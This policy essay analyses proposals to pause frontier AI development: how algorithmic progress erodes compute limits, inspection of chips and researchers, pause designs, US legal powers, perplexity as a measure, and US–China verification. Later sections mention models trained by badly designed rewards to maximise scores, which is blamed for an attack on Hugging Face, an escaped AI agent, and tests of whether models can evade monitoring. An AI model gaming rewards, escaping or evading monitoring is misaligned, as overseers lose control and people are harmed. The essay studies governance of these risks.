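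Most of this disagreement doesn't matter for a ban on large training runs alone, because such a ban frees chips for experiments. *g* might fall somewhat because companies could no longer exploit the gains that come with scale, but the research would continue.

### How a limit erodes in practice

*The Closing Window* describes what governments would need to do to restrain AI development for a long time. They would ban training above a threshold and move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that undermines the threshold and let foreign inspectors check all of this. People could keep using existing models.

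Better methods weaken this arrangement in two ways. First, the government has to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would ban training runs that were legal the year before. To preserve a hundredfold margin in the first example, it would have to cut the limit from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ within three and a half years if *g* is 3, and within 21 months if *g* is 10.

Second, training a dangerous model eventually becomes possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A hundred H100s running for a year can perform roughly 10²⁴ operations, one fifty-thousandth of what the dangerous model needs at the start. Better algorithms would close that gap in about ten years if they cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, and in under three years if they cut it by a factor of 60.

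Developers might use distributed training, which links many small clusters over the internet, to reach the restricted capabilities sooner. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a capable developer might evade both measures.

A government can reopen a data centre or change a threshold, but it can't make researchers forget a method. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

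The formula gives a deadline of months only if the margin is thin, meaning that a dangerous model needs little more compute than the limit permits. If it needs twice the permitted compute, the limit fails within eight months at any of the three rates, but if it needs a hundred times as much, even the fastest estimate gives more than a year. A pause that begins with layoffs may well start with a thin margin, as yams's critic warned on LessWrong.

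#### Checking on researchers

Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads. Barnett proposes keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, though some researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments would also have to convince each other that they had no secret programmes. Even an honest government would find this hard, since it would need to prove that something doesn't exist. A government that bars inspectors from military data centres will probably bar them from classified research too.

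Barnett believes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if the best of them stopped publishing and went to work in a government laboratory.

AI systems that can do the research themselves would remove this advantage, because interviews with people reveal little if a model generates the ideas and runs the experiments. Training that model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. No country has a reliable way to prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use AI, which is much harder than monitoring large training runs.

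Automated researchers would also speed up the erosion. Doubling the pace of research squares *g*, so a factor of 3 becomes 9 and the hundredfold margin lasts 2.1 years instead of 4.2. At ten times the pace, it lasts five months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats hardware limits as irrelevant if better software alone can keep speeding up progress. Phil Trammell is less sure, arguing in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that even millions of AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

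Restricting research would therefore be most useful before AI can do most of it. AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

### Objections to restricting research

Barnett concedes that limits on algorithmic research would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may also make a medical model cheaper, or let a university repeat work that only a large company could afford. Barnett wants to restrict only research that increases general capabilities, but researchers often can't tell in advance which research will do that.

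A law that covered only algorithms might also miss the main source of progress. Ho thinks most of the recent gains came from better training data, including text generated by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on environments for training agents. An effective law would have to cover thousands of people who write test questions and clean up text, most of whom don't think of themselves as AI researchers.

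Hodak's complaint about a surveillance state is more convincing when applied to research, because inspectors would have to question people about their ideas. In the United States, a ban on publishing methods would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

Such a ban could hide the information that regulators need most. Regulators can estimate *g* only because developers publish models and describe how they trained them. If the research continued in secret, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold without knowing how quickly better algorithms were weakening it. Company secrecy already causes part of this problem, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show.

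Lawmakers could restrict the compute used for experiments instead of the ideas. Barnett describes a monthly allowance for each developer, for example 10²¹ operations, which the chips could count. This would intrude on researchers much less than restricting ideas, and it would slow progress a great deal if Whitfill and colleagues are right. If Barnett's list of past improvements is the better guide, about half of the research could continue even under a strict allowance.

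The case for restricting research itself is weak for a short pause that starts with a wide margin, because the limit on computing power would probably outlast the pause. The case is much stronger for a ten-year pause, because a fixed limit would last that long only under the slowest estimates of *g*, unless lawmakers set it so low that it outlawed most of the models companies train today.

### Chips and algorithms together

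When a ban ends, a company can use both the chips and the methods that accumulated during it. Researchers call computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods "effective compute". If a company's computing power grows fourfold in a year, slightly less than OpenAI's did in 2025, and methods become three times more efficient, its effective compute could jump 12-fold (4 × 3) at the end of a one-year ban that covers only training. At the same rates, the jump after a two-year ban could be 144-fold.

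| What stops during the ban | Jump after one year | Jump after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs | 12 times | 144 times |
| Large training runs and growth in chips | 3 times | 9 times |
| Large training runs and research on methods | 4 times | 16 times |
| All of these | None | None |

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can complete rises with effective compute to the power of 0.454. As a rough guide, this means models after a one-year ban could handle tasks about three times as long as before, and after a two-year ban nearly ten times as long. The estimate is based on models released up to 2025, and progress has since been faster, so the real increase could be larger.

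In this example, better methods bring dangerous models closer to the legal limit during the ban and multiply the effect of the new chips afterwards. Stopping the growth in chips would help with both problems if research depends on compute for experiments. With experiments frozen at their current scale, methods would improve 2.1-fold in the first year instead of threefold, and 3.2-fold over two years instead of ninefold. Stopping chip growth would also be easier to enforce than a ban on research, because a handful of factories make virtually all of the world's advanced AI chips.

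## Whether a pause could last long enough to be useful

Limits on chips, training and research are effective only while governments enforce them. Once public pressure has produced a pause, someone has to check that companies obey it and decide when it ends. The anger or fear that started the pause may fade before then.

### Who would check, and what would end the pause

About a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four rules that the United States could impose without waiting for other countries.

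The simplest rule is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile data for later training runs and make their models cheaper to run. The project describes this halt as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under one of the other rules.

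The next option is to reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of that work and give its competitors the benefit. The project would start with a safety share of about 5%, because even if companies misused all of it, the harm would be small.

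Another rule would let companies use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then use a new model before companies used it to build its successor. One reader objected that developers would build up new capabilities without real-world evidence of whether the models were aligned, and that regulators would find it hard to define when training ends.

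The project's preferred option is to limit the risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. This rewards a company for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. American regulators limit aircraft to a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long accident records to work from, which AI assessors would lack. Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates.

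The project's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It begins with a worldwide halt to new training runs while they negotiate (hardlyworking1, *Executive summary*). The two countries then move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres, where each can inspect the other's work, and raise a shared limit on AI capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they stop again in the mid-2030s, when models are about as able as the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to align stronger ones. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

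The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published Fist and colleagues' recommended thresholds for automated research. Nothing stops until a company crosses a threshold, and IFP accepts that even then models might improve much faster than they do today.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the strictest design. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using current AI.

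| Design | What stops | Who checks | What ends or loosens it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary US halt | All improvement of frontier models | Outside or government auditors | Another rule is ready to replace it |
| Compute shares | Most capability research | Auditors, and anyone who reads the published research | The government changes the shares as it measures capability |
| Nine-month rule | Use of newer models in AI research | Auditors who can see how companies use their models | Each model becomes available after nine months |
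| Risk ceiling | Work that exceeds the permitted risk | Several independent assessors | A lower estimate of the risk |
| Plan A | New training at first, then anything above a shared ceiling | American and Chinese inspectors | Both countries agree to raise the ceiling |
| IFP thresholds | Some automated research, once a company crosses a threshold | Federal officials, using better information from companies | Safety work makes further automation acceptable |
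| MIRI agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | Member countries, which track chips and check their use | Development can proceed without the danger |

MIRI's exit condition protects best against a premature restart, but it has no deadline. The AI Futures Project considered and rejected a similar long halt, which it calls Plan S, mainly because it expects any such agreement to collapse eventually. Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project still conceded in a forum discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

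Hidden chips also limit how long an agreement can last. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheating country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%. That decade probably depends on Plan A's efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The hidden chips would have about one sixty-seventh of today's total computing power. If methods became three times more efficient each year, those chips could do what the whole stock can do now after 3.8 years, or after 1.8 years if methods became ten times more efficient each year.

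### What the US government could order

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no existing statute fits. None mentions training runs or the division of compute, so a president would have to stretch a law written for something else.

One possible legal basis for a pause is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict economic dealings during an emergency that comes largely from abroad. But the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise peacetime tariffs, and it counted against the government that no president had used the act to impose them before. No president has used it to slow a domestic technology either.

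The other candidate is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry towards national defence. Congress wrote it to increase production, so a court might reject an order that limited what data centres do. An order to reserve compute for customers or for cyber defence might fit the act better, because it would redirect production without reducing it, but no court has considered this.

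Even if a suitable statute already exists, an agency normally has to publish a draft rule, collect comments, answer them and issue a final version, which takes 12 to 24 months. Companies can then sue, and a judge can suspend the rule while the case continues. If Congress first had to pass a new law and fund an agency to enforce it, the whole process would probably take four to six years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect coding to be fully automated somewhere between 2027 and 2030, so a pause that required a new law would probably begin too late to precede it.

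Not every step toward a pause has to be slow. An agency can skip the public comment period for a rule if it shows good cause, such as an emergency. Congress can also write a prohibition that takes effect without any agency rule. In April 2024 it passed a law banning TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold it, about seven weeks after the sponsors introduced their bill. The ban took effect the following January. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept renewing that order for months. A president who disliked a pause could also decline to enforce it.

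Other readers pointed out that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 2001 attacks, and that the government held back several finished models in 2026 without any new law. Stopping a company from training a model would be harder than holding back a finished one. The project acknowledges that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress. METR investigated Anthropic's research with the company's permission, which Anthropic can withdraw.

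A new federal law could also make a pause harder. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, argued that a draft bill leaked from the company seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model's development or release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports this criticism but judges the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would also have overridden parts of state law, although Amodei's second essay on pacing says states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). For now, state laws mostly produce information. California's law requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

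### What a legal limit should measure

Recent disclosures have badly weakened the case for using training compute, the usual choice, to define what a pause prohibits. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A ban on training runs larger than Grok 4's would have allowed all of those models.

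On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. It also revealed that in September OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, without knowing whether its competitors held themselves to similar standards. A shared limit would keep a cautious company from falling behind less cautious competitors.

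Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower score means better predictions. On test data from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. A model that scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

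Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that essay, expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say what they will be. Pachocki's main argument for perplexity is that it can show that a model is unusually strong before anyone knows what the model can do. Benchmarks test abilities that somebody has already thought of, and strong models soon get nearly everything on them right. Pachocki wants companies to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

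In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) reported Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the idea of a shared measure, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. Perplexity measures a model after pre-training and does not account for the effects of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models and those models' scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

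| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have missed most of the company's progress in that period. For example, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable.

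Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if a law restricts only pre-training. More reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous, because badly designed rewards train them to maximize scores, and OpenAI partly blamed such training for the attack on Hugging Face. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

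Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains made after pre-training and that companies test on different data. The two views are therefore closer than they first appear, and a law could use perplexity as an early warning and base the limit on tests of finished models. But each extra measure gives companies another result to dispute, which could seriously weaken a pause that one of them wants to end.

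### How long rivals would allow

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would have no new ones to copy. A pause by the United States alone could therefore last about a year before the government had to choose between ending it and losing the lead.

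In Gan's model, a one-year pause can greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on safety research. They could also use the time to protect their models from theft. The project warns that American companies can't yet keep out hackers working for a foreign government, so if a company races ahead, China may steal its best model.

A longer pause needs China's agreement. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the results, without a global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who estimate that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Alexander says the technology would take one to two years to prepare, so if work on it began only when an American pause did, the American lead could be gone before anyone could verify a deal. Without any preparation, the two countries might have to switch off most of their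 AI chips temporarily to reassure each other.

Even perfect inspection would not settle who keeps the lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably refuse those terms. If the deal preserved a large American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. The project replies that China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. This explains why China might sign, but it strengthens Friedman's point about Washington.

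The two governments have started with something much smaller, the hotline for AI incidents that the White House moved to set up in September 2026. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but neither side can use it to check what the other is training. IFP wants the two countries to use their existing dialogue on AI to agree on guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them.

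### How the trigger would affect the length of a pause

No government has paused frontier AI development, so any link between what triggers a pause and how long it lasts has to be inferred from polls, earlier halts and the designs of proposed pauses.

A pause triggered by unemployment would probably start with the broadest support. But existing models would stay in use, and employers would keep finding new uses for them. Pause designs that require companies to spend 70% or 100% of their compute on customers could even speed up job losses, because AI services would probably become cheaper and replace more workers. Voters who had demanded a pause to save jobs might see layoffs continue and decide that the pause had failed.

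A recovery in employment would also weaken support for a pause, because most supporters would lose their reason for it even if no one had learned to control stronger models. Alarm about automation faded in the mid-1960s when American unemployment fell.

Compensation might have the same effect, since most people in Jacobs's survey said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. Plan A includes a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and grows with the production of compute. Recipients would have a financial reason to want AI development to continue, which could make the slow, supervised growth in Plan A more popular but would undermine a full stop like MIRI's.

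A coalition formed to protect jobs would have little reason to ban safety research, which itself replaces few workers, or to defend it. A hastily written ban on "AI research" could therefore include it by accident. Some safety research also conflicts with the coalition's interests, because it makes models more reliable, and many employers hold back from replacing workers because models are unreliable. A union could reasonably object to a rule that reserved a quarter of the industry's compute for such research.

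An accident would probably produce a coalition that wanted safety research, since people would expect someone to find out what went wrong, but its support might fade faster. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, even though the attack on Hugging Face happened in between. A company can also announce that it has fixed the fault, as OpenAI did when it resumed its paused training after two weeks. A deadly accident would be harder to forget, but a convincing fix would still remove the stated reason for the pause.

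A pause prompted by insiders' warnings would depend less on public attention. The scientists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 kept to their agreement for seven months and then replaced it with rules. AI researchers could judge better than voters whether a technical condition for restarting had been met. But they work for the companies that would want to restart, and a pause that relied on their agreement could end as soon as enough of them changed their minds.

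How long a pause lasts may depend less on what triggered it than on whether it continues or ends by default. The American pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted more than three years, long after most people had forgotten the laboratory mishaps behind it, because the money stayed frozen until officials had approved a new review process. If a law paused frontier AI development until companies met a stated safety test, they would need new legislation to end the pause early, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. If the law expired after a year, supporters of the pause would have to find those votes again, perhaps after unemployment had fallen or an accident had left the news.
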